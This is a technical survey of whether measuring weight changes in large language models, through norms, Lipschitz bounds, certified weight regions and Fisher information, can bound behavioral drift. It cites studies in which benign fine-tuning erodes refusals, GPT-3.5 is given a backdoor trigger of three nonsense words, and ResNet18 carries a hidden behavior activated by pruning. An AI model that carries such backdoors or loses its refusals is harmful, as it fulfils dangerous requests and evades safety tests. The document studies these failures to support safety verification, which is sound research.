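# Bounding behavioral drift from small weight changes in large models

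## Weight updates, behavior and how each is measured

A large language model continues text, and what it writes depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers often change these weights by training the model further on new data, rounding the weights so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, or combining two models into one. The resulting model may behave differently from the one that passed the original safety tests, and repeating all those tests takes time and money. If a measurement of the weights could bound how much behavior has changed, developers might not need to repeat every test.

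A language model is a function that takes weights $\theta$ and a prompt $x$ and returns a probability $p_\theta(v \mid x)$ for every token $v$ (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. To generate text, a program picks a token, appends it to the text and calls the function again. A *weight update* is the difference $\Delta = \theta' - \theta$ between the weights $\theta'$ after a change and the weights $\theta$ before it, whatever the cause of the change. *Behavioral drift* is the resulting change in what the model does on a stated set of prompts.

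### Where weight updates come from

Full fine-tuning continues training on new examples and can change every weight. When the examples pair prompts with desired answers, it is called supervised fine-tuning. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and adds a low-rank matrix to each chosen weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-32 addition has about 262,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which many papers group with reinforcement learning, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

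Other updates need little or no training. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, which adds a rounding error to each one. Pruning sets some weights to zero. Merging combines several fine-tuned models that share a base, and it often works because loss tends to stay low along the line between their weights (linear mode connectivity). *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) describes a merging method that subtracts the base weights from each fine-tuned model, keeps the largest change for every weight, and adds a scaled version of the result back to the base.

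These operations can undo one another. *DAQ* (2026) gives a simple example in which fine-tuning moves a weight from 5.0 to 5.3 and rounding to the nearest integer returns it to 5. The rounding error is small, but it erases the entire change that fine-tuning made to the weight.

### How far the weights moved

The distance between two sets of weights is usually Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a single matrix this is the Frobenius norm, $\|\Delta W\|_F$. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to the four attention matrices of each layer together, which gives one number per layer.

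The absolute size of an update is hard to interpret without the scale of the weights, so many papers divide the update's norm by that of the original weights, $\|\Delta\| / \|\theta\|$. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, compared released checkpoints of several open models and found that supervised fine-tuning had moved the weights by 15 to 16% of their norm. Reinforcement learning directly from the base model had moved them by 0.06 to 0.15%, and DPO by roughly 0.01 to 0.1%. Small updates therefore vary widely in size, and some ordinary fine-tuning updates are not small.

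In *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020) argue for taking the ratio layer by layer, because a network applies its layers in sequence and relative errors multiply. Their smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by two numbers, $a$ and $b$. If $a$ changes by a fraction $r_a$ of its size and $b$ by a fraction $r_b$, the output changes by at most the fraction $(1 + r_a)(1 + r_b) - 1$. A 10% change to each factor can therefore change the output by 21%. A single total over all layers doesn't show how large the change is relative to each layer. A step of length 1 is only a 1% change to a layer of norm 100, but it can erase everything a layer of norm 1 has learned.

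The spectral norm of an update is the largest factor by which the matrix $\Delta W$ can stretch any input vector. Unlike the Frobenius norm, it depends on how concentrated the update is in a few directions. For example, adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry of a 100-by-100 matrix is an update with Frobenius norm 1 and spectral norm 0.1, whereas adding 1 to a single entry is an update for which both norms are 1.

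Counting the weights that changed is a simple but unreliable measure, because the result can depend on the number format used in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by no more than $10^{-5}$. They found that 68.5 to 96% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with only 6 to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) traced the sparsity of the weight changes in their own runs to the 16-bit format bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so very small updates round back to the old value. The same training in 32-bit numbers performed identically but produced no sparsity.

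Other counts of changed weights vary just as widely, depending on the format and the cutoff. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of weights changed in every post-trained variant of Qwen3-14B, including those trained with reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses a stricter cutoff, one percent of the standard deviation of the weights in the same matrix, and reports that no weight crossed it after reinforcement learning.

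### How far the behavior moved

The most direct comparison runs both models over the same text and compares their next-token distributions at every position. Write $p$ for the original model's distribution at one position and $q$ for the new model's. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, works out two quantities there and averages each over all positions:

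$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\bigl[\ln p(v) - \ln q(v)\bigr], \qquad V(p, q) = \tfrac12 \sum_v |q(v) - p(v)| .$$

The KL divergence is measured in nats, and its value depends on which model comes first. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. The flip rate is the share of positions at which the two models have different top-ranked tokens.

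Total variation, KL divergence and change in the top choice can rank the same updates differently, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusing token 95% of the time and a complying one 5% of the time, and an update moves these to 85% and 15%. Total variation is 0.10, the KL divergence is 0.051 nats (0.070 in the other direction), and the top choice stays the same. If an update instead moves a 55–45 split to 45–55, total variation is again 0.10 and the KL divergence is lower, at 0.020 nats, but the top choice flips. It flips because the *margin*, the gap between first and second choice that a perturbation must close, was much smaller. If the program always takes the top token, only the second update changes the opening token. If it samples at random, the first update also matters because it triples the chance of a complying start.

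Averaging divergence over all positions also hides rare but decisive tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) had a base model answer competition mathematics problems and swapped in tokens from its reinforcement-trained version only where the two models disagreed strongly. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, about 38 per answer, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the level of the trained model. The other positions lower the average divergence but are little help in predicting the outcome.

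Safety studies mostly count whole answers instead. The *compliance rate*, which many papers call attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Another language model usually grades the answers, and its grading rules affect the rate, so rates from different papers are hard to compare. A model that refuses everything has a compliance rate of zero, so a second measure is needed, the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. An update can raise either rate. Some researchers also examine the model's refusal direction, a direction in the internal activations along which refusal and compliance separate.

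### Why distance does not settle behavior

Two sets of weights can be arbitrarily far apart and still compute the same function. One example is the two-layer network $f(x) = w_2 \cdot \max(0, w_1 x)$, which has a single hidden unit. The function $\max(0, z)$ is the rectifier, or ReLU, and scaling its input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. Multiplying $w_1$ by any positive factor and dividing $w_2$ by the same factor therefore leaves every output unchanged. If $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$, a factor of 10 changes the weights to 20 and 0.3, and an input of 1 still gives 6. The distance between the old and new weights is $\sqrt{18^2 + 2.7^2} \approx 18.2$, about five times the norm of the original weights, and larger factors increase it without limit. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this rescaling for networks with full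 weight matrices.

In the same toy network, a small weight change can also have a large effect on behavior. When the weights are 20 and 0.3, setting the second to zero is a step of length 0.3, or 1.5% of the norm, but it makes the network return zero for every input. At the original weights, zeroing the second layer takes a step of 3, or 83% of the norm. Measuring relative distance per layer fixes this problem, because the second layer changes by 100% in both cases. However, the harmless rescaling still counts as a change of 900% in the first layer and 90% in the second.

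Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow the same rescaling between the value and output matrices of an attention head, which are multiplied together with no nonlinearity in between. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) points out that rescaling is only one of several such ambiguities. A measure unaffected by rescaling may therefore still be affected by another. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to rescale the weights much by accident, and the practical concern is small weight changes that have large effects.

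Experiments on full-size models show that the effect of a weight change depends on the starting weights as well as the change itself. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compares Qwen3-32B with a randomly initialized copy after rounding both to a 4-bit format. The rounding distorted the two sets of weights almost equally, as measured by cosine similarity, but the relative error in the final internal state was 6.7 times larger in the randomly initialized copy.

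### The puzzle of harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known case of unwanted drift in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, using the officially recommended settings. They then gave it 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly, another harmless dataset, had a similar but milder effect on both models.

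Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage, which fits the idea that bigger steps do more harm. More passes over the data did not always increase it, which fits that idea less well. Later work confirms the central finding. Alssum and colleagues saw safety fall after fine-tuning on mathematics, sentiment and code data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised the compliance rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4% with 100 harmless examples.

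### Every update, a typical update, this update

Whether a measurement on the weights could have given warning of the behavioral drift depends on which question it is meant to answer. The literature often conflates three different questions.

A worst-case safety guarantee must hold for every update within a given distance, including updates that no sensible developer would make. Dinh and colleagues use a worst-case measure, the largest rise in loss anywhere in a ball around the trained weights. Bernstein and colleagues prove a worst-case bound for simple layered networks, which holds for every update that meets its conditions.

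One can instead ask whether a *typical* update of that size is safe, but the answer depends on whether "typical" refers to random noise, rounding errors, or the fine-tuning jobs that customers submit. Shiromani used the Fisher information matrix to estimate how much more a real update changes the outputs, measured by KL divergence, than a random update of equal size. The ratio was about 5 for supervised fine-tuning and between 378 and 22,570 for DPO. For small steps, KL grows with the square of the distance, so at the top of that range a random update would have to be about 150 times longer to produce the same divergence. A developer who perturbed the weights at random and saw no change in behavior would therefore learn very little about the effect of DPO.

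One can also ask whether a particular update is safe. The developer has both models and can test them, so a weight measurement is useful only if it takes less work than testing or covers prompts that the test leaves out. A test can miss prompts that trigger harmful behavior. For example, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with three nonsense words, and to answer those that did. The resulting model's answers received the worst harmfulness grade on 4.2% of plain harmful requests and on 63.3% of the same requests with the three words added.

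A *guarantee* holds for every update in a stated set, while a *predictor* is right on average over the updates that someone has tested. For example, the top token at any single position is guaranteed not to change until total variation reaches half the gap between the two leading probabilities. This guarantee is loose. According to Felicio, the bound on flips that follows from total variation allows several times more flips than compression produces. Felicio also measured 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models and found that the flip rate was about 1.05 times total variation, with the ratio between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. This predictor is far sharper than the bound, but it later missed on computer code for two new models, where the ratio fell below one. It also gives no guarantee against an adversary who picks the update on purpose, because it is an average over other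 people's updates.

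## Worst-case guarantees from Lipschitz bounds and certified regions

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its argument. For a language model with a fixed prompt, the argument is the weights and the output is the scores (logits) that the model computes for all possible next tokens. A developer who knew this constant could multiply it by the weight distance to get a limit on how far the scores can move. The limit would hold for every update of that size, including one an attacker designed.

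Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is intractable, so researchers use upper bounds. They usually bound each layer's constant separately and multiply the results.

### Multiplying through the layers

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the standard bound on how much a network's output can change when its input changes. A matrix stretches a vector by at most the matrix's spectral norm, and activation functions such as ReLU do not increase the distance between two inputs. A simple layered network can therefore magnify a change in its input by at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. A similar argument bounds the effect of changes to the weights.

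Take a network of $L$ layers. Layer $l$ multiplies its input by a matrix $W_l$ and applies an activation function that has Lipschitz constant 1 and returns zero at zero. Suppose every matrix has spectral norm at most $s$, and an update changes each one by a matrix of spectral norm at most $es$, so that $e$ is the relative change. Write $z_l$ for the original network's vector after layer $l$, $z'_l$ for the updated network's, and $d_l$ for the distance between them. Before the activation function, the difference between the two networks is

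$$W'_l z'_{l-1} - W_l z_{l-1} = W'_l\,(z'_{l-1} - z_{l-1}) + (W'_l - W_l)\, z_{l-1}.$$

The first term on the right is the error from earlier layers, which layer $l$ stretches by at most $s(1+e)$. The other term is the error that layer $l$ adds. It is at most $es$ times the length of $z_{l-1}$, which is itself at most $s^{l-1}\|x\|$ for an input $x$. Hence

$$d_l \le s(1+e)\,d_{l-1} + e\,s^l\,\|x\|, \qquad d_0 = 0,$$

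and working through the layers one by one gives

$$d_L \le \|x\|\; s^L\bigl[(1+e)^L - 1\bigr].$$

For 32 layers and a relative change of 0.1% in each, the bracket is about 0.0325. If $s = 1$, the output therefore moves by at most about 0.03 times the input norm. If $s = 2$, the bound is about $1.4 \times 10^8$ times the input norm, because $2^{32}$ is about 4.3 billion. The GELU activation function, which many language models use, has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.13, which multiplies the bound by another 50 over 32 layers.

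Some networks reach the large figure for $s = 2$. If every layer doubles a positive input, raising every weight by 0.1% changes the output by exactly the amount in the formula. The output of that network is also 4.3 billion times its input, so the relative change is only about 3%. In a trained network, the layers do not all stretch the same direction, and the real output is far smaller than $s^L\|x\|$. The bound still covers the worst case, so it can exceed the output by many orders of magnitude.

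A Lipschitz constant near 2 per layer is hard to avoid in transformers, because they add each block's output to its input (a residual connection). *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a block with constant 1 can then double the difference between two inputs at every layer. The weight update changes the block but not the copied input, which roughly halves the bound. For 32 such blocks, the bound is still about $7 \times 10^7$ times the input norm.

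### From a change in scores to a change of choice

A limit on the scores matters only in relation to the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove the condition that connects them. Let $\gamma$ be the margin and $L_\theta$ the Lipschitz constant of the scores with respect to the weights, both for one fixed input. The top choice cannot change if

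$$\gamma > 2^{(p-1)/p}\, L_\theta\, \|\Delta\|_p ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_p$ is the $p$-norm. For the Euclidean norm, $p = 2$ and the factor in front is $\sqrt2$. It comes from the cheapest way to close the gap: the top score falls by $\gamma/2$ and the runner-up rises by $\gamma/2$, a movement of Euclidean length $\gamma/\sqrt2$. If the update cannot move the scores that far, the order of the top two survives. The choice can be a classifier's label or a language model's next token.

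Evans and Tanner checked the condition on a ten-layer linear network by retraining one layer at a time until a chosen training point changed class. Every successful change was at least as large as the bound required, and the changes were closer to the bound than its worst-case growth with depth would suggest. Linearity helped because the later layers of a linear network, unlike those of a nonlinear one, multiply into a single matrix, whose norm can be far below the product of the separate norms.

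They also prove that allowing changes to more layers never raises the smallest total change needed to reach a given output. A certificate that assumes only one layer changes therefore does not cover full fine-tuning, which can reach the same output with a smaller total change.

A pruning experiment illustrates how conservative the condition can be. Evans and Tanner trained ResNet18, an image classifier, to carry a hidden behavior that pruning would activate, and tracked the label of a single image as more weights were removed. The image's margin was 2.55 and the estimated constant was about 564, so the condition ruled out a changed label for updates of Euclidean norm below about 0.0032. Removing 10% of the weights produced an update of norm 0.0020, and the label stayed the same. It also stayed the same at 16%, where the norm was 0.0726, more than 20 times the limit, and changed at 17%, where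 the norm was 0.0914.

Even the lower threshold is not quite proven, because Evans and Tanner estimated the Lipschitz constant from the slope of the scores at the original weights. A certificate needs a limit on the slope everywhere between the old weights and the new ones. On Phi-2, a small language model, the same kind of estimate suggested that compression from a full rank of 2,560 to about 2,100 would leave the outputs on the tested samples unchanged.

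### Attention has no global constant

Attention, the step that mixes information between tokens, is a further obstacle to applying the layer-by-layer method to a standard transformer. It takes the dot product of one token's query vector with every token's key vector, turns the results into weights with the softmax function, and returns the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors.

Dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant because it multiplies queries by keys before the softmax and attention weights by values after it. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the softmax itself at least halves any change in its input, and reports measured factors of up to 0.4995 on the attention scores of Qwen3. The effect of the products shows up with just three tokens whose vectors are the single numbers $q$, $R$ and $-R$, with every weight equal to 1. At $q = 0$, the first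 token attends equally to all three, and its output is zero. If $q$ moves slightly, the output changes at a rate of $(1 + 2R^2)/3$, which is 67 for $R = 10$ and 6,667 for $R = 100$. This rate grows without limit as $R$ increases, so no single constant bounds it for every $R$.

Kim and colleagues proved the general result in 2021, and *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) lists it among the main obstacles to Lipschitz guarantees for transformers. The Lipschitz constant is finite if the inputs stay within a ball, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes. One of the tighter bounds that Luo and colleagues reproduce grows roughly with the square of the ball's radius and the square root of the number of tokens.

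For a fixed prompt, the attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so a finite Lipschitz constant for weight updates exists only if the weights, like the inputs, stay within a bounded set. Standard transformers keep the inputs to attention bounded by rescaling each token's vector first (layer normalization), but this rescaling has a very steep slope for vectors close to zero.

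### Transformers with enforced constants

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers that have a known Lipschitz constant by construction. They replaced the residual sum with a weighted average, divided the attention scores by the vector dimension $d$ instead of its square root, and removed layer normalization. They also limited the norms of the weight matrices after every training step. Tightening these limits lowers the constant but makes the model worse at predicting text. For models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text, lowering the constant made predictions much worse.

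| Limit on matrix norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| none (standard design) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The norms in the table are spectral norms rescaled for the matrix's shape. On a much easier task, keeping the Lipschitz constant small did not hurt performance. A transformer of about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a constant below 2, and its loss was lower than that of a public baseline, though the baseline may have been poorly tuned.

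These constants describe changes to the input, but they also matter for weight updates, because changing an early layer changes the input to later layers. If the weight constant were also near $10^{264}$, a margin of 10 would certify only updates smaller than about $10^{-263}$. The smallest positive bfloat16 number is about $10^{-40}$, so the certificate would not cover any update.

The model's real sensitivity is probably far below $10^{264}$. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard design. A low Lipschitz constant also means little on its own, because dividing all the scores by 1,000 divides both the constant and every margin by 1,000.

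### From one number to a region

A Lipschitz bound uses one number for all directions of weight change, so it treats every weight as if it were the most sensitive one. A *certified region* is a set of weight settings that all provably satisfy a stated property. It can be wide along weights that hardly affect the property and narrow along those that affect it strongly.

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) introduced InterContiNet, a method for networks that learn several tasks in sequence. It gives every weight an interval and shrinks the intervals until the worst-case loss on the old task is acceptable. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this approach to certify model updates. The general method is intended for regulators who approve planned updates in advance, among others.

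They start by defining what a safe way of updating is. Let $\phi(\theta, x, y)$ measure failure on an example $x$ with correct answer $y$, for instance 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Let $P$ be the distribution from which the examples come. An update mechanism $M$ takes the current weights and any new dataset $D'$ and returns a weight update. It is $\delta$-safe if

$$\text{for every } D': \quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\bigl[\phi(\theta + M(\theta, D'),\, x,\, y)\bigr] \le \delta .$$

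The words "for every" make this a worst-case guarantee. The average error must stay at or below $\delta$ even when the new data is built to destroy the old behavior. The definition doesn't require the model to learn the new data well, so a mechanism that never changes a weight is safe as long as the original model meets the limit.

A certified region $T$ is then a connected set of weights that contains $\theta$ and in which every point has average error at most $\delta$. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call it a locally invariant domain. Any mechanism that returns only weights inside $T$ is $\delta$-safe, whatever data or training algorithm it uses. The task is to find a region large enough to be useful.

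### Interval bounds on a toy neuron

Searching over all shapes is intractable, so the method uses boxes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. To certify a box, the method must bound the network's error for every combination of weights inside it at once. Interval bound propagation does this by carrying a lower and an upper limit through the network in place of each number.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −0.2, so its output is $h = 2 \times 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.8$. If each weight can vary by up to 0.1 either way, the first product lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between −0.3 and −0.1, so $h$ lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the score of the correct class is $h$ times a third weight, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1, that score lies between 0.45 and 1.21. If the competing class has a fixed score of 0.4, the correct class scores higher for every choice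 of weights within these ranges.

If the weights may vary by 0.15 instead, the lowest possible score for the correct class falls to about 0.30, and the certificate fails for this example. In a full classifier, every score has an interval, and the method compares the lowest score of the correct class with the highest scores of the others. Averaging the worst-case errors over a set of examples gives an upper limit on the average error anywhere in the box. The calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

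### Searching for a large box and projecting into it

Write $\alpha$ for the interval ends, $|T(\alpha)|$ for the size of the box and $\bar\phi(\alpha)$ for the average worst-case error from interval propagation. The search looks for the largest box with $\bar\phi(\alpha) \le \delta$ by working with

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha, \lambda) = |T(\alpha)| + \lambda\,\bigl[\delta - \bar\phi(\alpha)\bigr], \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

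The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for exceeding the error limit. The search alternates between adjusting $\alpha$ to increase $\mathcal{L}$ and adjusting $\lambda$ to decrease it. The box grows while the penalty is low. Once the error bound exceeds $\delta$, the penalty rises until the box shrinks. This is a *primal-dual* method, where $\alpha$ contains the primal variables and $\lambda$ is the dual variable.

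Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search instead uses the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The method then computes the certificate from the actual worst-case accuracy.

The largest box is often not the most useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that a long search widens the intervals of weights that have little effect on the output and leaves the influential ones almost fixed. They therefore save boxes during the search and certify each one. They can also guide the search with estimates of each weight's importance, for example from the Fisher information matrix.

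The method keeps weights inside the certified box by projection, which moves any weight outside its interval to the nearest endpoint. Suppose fine-tuning moves the toy neuron's weights from 0.5 and −0.2 to 0.75 and −0.15. The certified intervals run from 0.4 to 0.6 and from −0.3 to −0.1, so the method sets the first weight to 0.6 and leaves the second unchanged. The box comes with a proof, whereas other training methods project updates onto directions that a heuristic marks as harmless. For several tasks in sequence, the method projects onto the intersection of their boxes.

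Some related work loosens the constraint or applies it elsewhere. *HINT* (2024) generates the intervals with a second network, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say it lacks hard constraints and is therefore not strictly sound. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) certifies intervals for the outputs of individual neurons. If a neuron's output falls outside its interval after retraining, the method shifts that neuron's bias.

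### Results on digits, images and text classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer on Split-MNIST, which divides a collection of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, learned in turn. In the hardest setting, where the network must tell apart all the digits seen so far, its measured accuracy was competitive with that of heuristic methods that offer no guarantee. The certified accuracy was lower but still informative. InterContiNet's intervals tended to collapse, which left the network little room to learn.

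The guarantee restricts what the network can learn next. In a two-task version of the hardest setting, a network confined to an ordinary certified box reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the search had some data from the second task and froze the 82.5% of weights that mattered least for it. Without such data, steering the search achieved at most 39%. The results varied between runs, with standard deviations of 18 and 25 points. A developer who knows roughly what customers will train on can therefore offer a much more useful region.

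The Split-CIFAR experiment used small photographs and a ResNet18. The researchers trained the whole network on the first task but afterwards changed only the final classifier, and they computed the certified region for that classifier alone. When the task stayed the same and only the kinds of images changed, the certified method's measured accuracy was consistently higher than that of the heuristic methods. Its certified accuracy was lower than their measured accuracy, as expected for a worst-case figure.

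The experiments with language models have a similar design. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a single linear layer to recognize hate speech in the Jigsaw comment collection, using text embeddings (the vectors a language model computes to represent a text) from models by OpenAI, Voyage, Alibaba and others. They then certified a box for that layer and fine-tuned it within the box on five other hate-speech datasets. In a second experiment, they took a sentiment classifier for English reviews and fine-tuned it on other languages.

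In both experiments the certificates guaranteed a nontrivial share of the original accuracy, sometimes with slightly worse performance on the new data. The paper presents this as the first evidence that formal guarantees against forgetting work in practical language-model systems. However, the language models' own weights never changed, so the experiments avoid the method's main weakness. With a single linear layer and fixed inputs, interval propagation is exact for each example, because each class's score has its own weights.

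### Why the intervals loosen with depth

Interval propagation ignores the dependencies between quantities, and every additional layer creates more of them. Suppose a hidden value $h$ lies between 0.5 and 1.1, the score of the correct class is $h$, and the score of the wrong class is $0.9h$. The correct class always scores higher. But interval propagation gives the two scores the intervals 0.5 to 1.1 and 0.45 to 0.99, which overlap, so it cannot certify the result.

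Wide layers loosen interval bounds further. Consider a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns whose entries are ±1/64 with random signs. Its spectral norm is about 2, so it at most roughly doubles the length of an error. Interval propagation ignores the signs, so if every input is uncertain by $r$, every output becomes uncertain by $4{,}096 \times r/64 = 64r$. After two such layers, the factor is 4,096.

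Early layers are affected most, because their intervals pass through every later layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that in a deep enough network the search may leave these layers effectively frozen. They argue that the method works in principle for models of any size, since it needs only a starting set of weights and a projection. Its certificates are sound at any size, but they can be too narrow to permit any useful training.

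### What the average hides

The certificate limits an average over the distribution $P$, so a model can keep its certified accuracy while failing completely on a rare kind of input. If 1% of the test requests concern biological weapons and the original model refuses everything harmful, a certificate for an average refusal rate of 98% would allow an update that makes the model answer every request about biological weapons.

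*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) constrains individual examples instead. It repairs a text classifier by changing one layer near its end, using a small update that corrects a list of wrong predictions while keeping a minimum margin on a second list of predictions that must not change. The calculation uses a linear approximation, so the method repeats it as the weights move and checks the real network afterwards. On two transformers, every prediction on both lists came out as required. For each corrected example, the method also certifies a radius within which the label cannot change, equal to the margin divided by twice a Lipschitz bound for the last two layers. The radius applies to the vector that enters the repaired layer, so a developer cannot easily tell which rewordings of the text it covers. The predictions that must not change have no certified radius and are only tested in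 the final check.

### How much the sample can certify

Nobody can compute the average over $P$ exactly, so the method estimates it from a sample of $N$ examples. For an error measure between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that with probability at least $1 - \beta$, the true average exceeds the sample average by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}} .$$

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this comes to 0.0387, or about 3.9 percentage points. To certify 90% accuracy, the worst-case accuracy on the sample must be at least 93.9%. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 15,000 examples. The inequality is looser than necessary when failures are rare. If no weights in the region fail on any of 1,000 examples, an exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the true failure rate at the same confidence.

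The inequality assumes that the region was chosen without using the sample. A search that widens the box until the error on a sample just reaches $\delta$ violates this assumption, because it fits the box to that sample's random variation. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues require held-out data in their theory, but their algorithm, as written, trains the network and computes the region on the same dataset. A sound procedure needs a separate sample that was not used to train the network or compute the region.

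Certifying several saved boxes and keeping the best one also increases the slack. The Split-MNIST settings save a box every 20 steps of a 200-step search, for a total of ten. If the 95% confidence is to hold for all ten at once, the slack with 1,000 examples grows from 3.9 to about 5.1 percentage points. The choice of fine-tuning data requires no such correction, because a certificate that holds for the box holds for all the weights inside it, even if an attacker has seen the certification sample.

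### What a certificate for refusals would need

A language model's refusal is a property of a whole answer, so one way to extend a classifier's single-label guarantee to it is to certify that the answer does not change at all. Suppose the original and updated models always output their top token, and the original refuses a request in 100 tokens. If the margin condition holds at all 100 positions, the updated model writes the same refusal, because each unchanged token leaves it with the same text to continue. The position with the smallest ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant limits how large a weight change can be certified for the whole answer.

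With random sampling, suppose the total variation distance between the original and modified models' next-token distributions stays below 0.001 after every possible beginning of the answer. Then over 100 tokens, the probability of any outcome, including compliance, changes by less than 0.1. Both versions are stricter than safety requires, since a reworded refusal would fail the test. Certifying only a refusing first token is not enough, because a model can begin with an apology and then comply.

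Such a certificate is feasible for one narrow kind of update. If only the final matrix that turns internal vectors into token scores may change, and the model does not share that matrix with its input layer, interval bounds are exact for each token's score. Certifying an update to earlier layers would require useful bounds through dozens of layers of attention and normalization. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did not test any generative model.

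The developer would also have to choose the requests. A sample of ordinary harmful requests is weak evidence of how the model will respond to prompts that an attacker writes to get around the refusal, because those prompts come from a different distribution. The certificate would also need a separate limit on refusals of harmless requests.

Finally, the certified region must be large enough to include the updates that customers want. Supervised fine-tuning moved the models that Shiromani measured by 15 to 16% of their norm, far beyond any distance that a layer-product bound could cover. Developers could not avoid this problem by freezing only a small set of safety-relevant weights, because they would not know which ones to freeze. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) found that the weights that current methods identify as safety-relevant overlap poorly from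 one dataset to another.

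## Local theory of sensitive directions

Most updates don't go in the most sensitive direction, but a Lipschitz bound treats them all as if they did. Local theory instead measures how strongly behavior responds to changes in each direction, starting from the developer's current weights. These measurements come from derivatives at a single point, so they are accurate only for updates small enough that the derivatives barely change along the way.

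### From KL divergence to the Fisher matrix

Take a prompt $x$ and let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives the whole answer $y$. The KL divergence between the original and the updated model is the average of $\ln p_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln p_{\theta+\Delta}(y \mid x)$ over the answers the original model would give. For a small update $\Delta$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\ln p_{\theta+\Delta} \approx \ln p_\theta + s^\top\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top\bigl(\nabla^2 \ln p_\theta\bigr)\Delta, \qquad s = \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

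The average of $s$ over the model's own answers is zero, because the probabilities of all answers sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so their gradients cancel. Differentiating that sum a second time shows that the average of $\nabla^2 \ln p_\theta$ is minus the average of $ss^\top$. Only a quadratic term survives:

$$D(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+\Delta}) \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F \Delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\bigl[ss^\top\bigr].$$

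$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. If the average also runs over a set of safety prompts, the formula estimates behavioral drift on those prompts.

The approximation is easy to check on a model with one weight and one decision. Let the weight be the log-odds of refusing, and let the model refuse with probability $p = 0.95$. The Fisher information is $p(1-p) = 0.0475$. Lowering the weight by 0.1 gives an estimated divergence of 0.00024 nats, about 3% below the true value. Lowering it by 3 instead reduces the refusal probability to 49%. The estimate is 0.21 nats, but the true divergence is 0.52.

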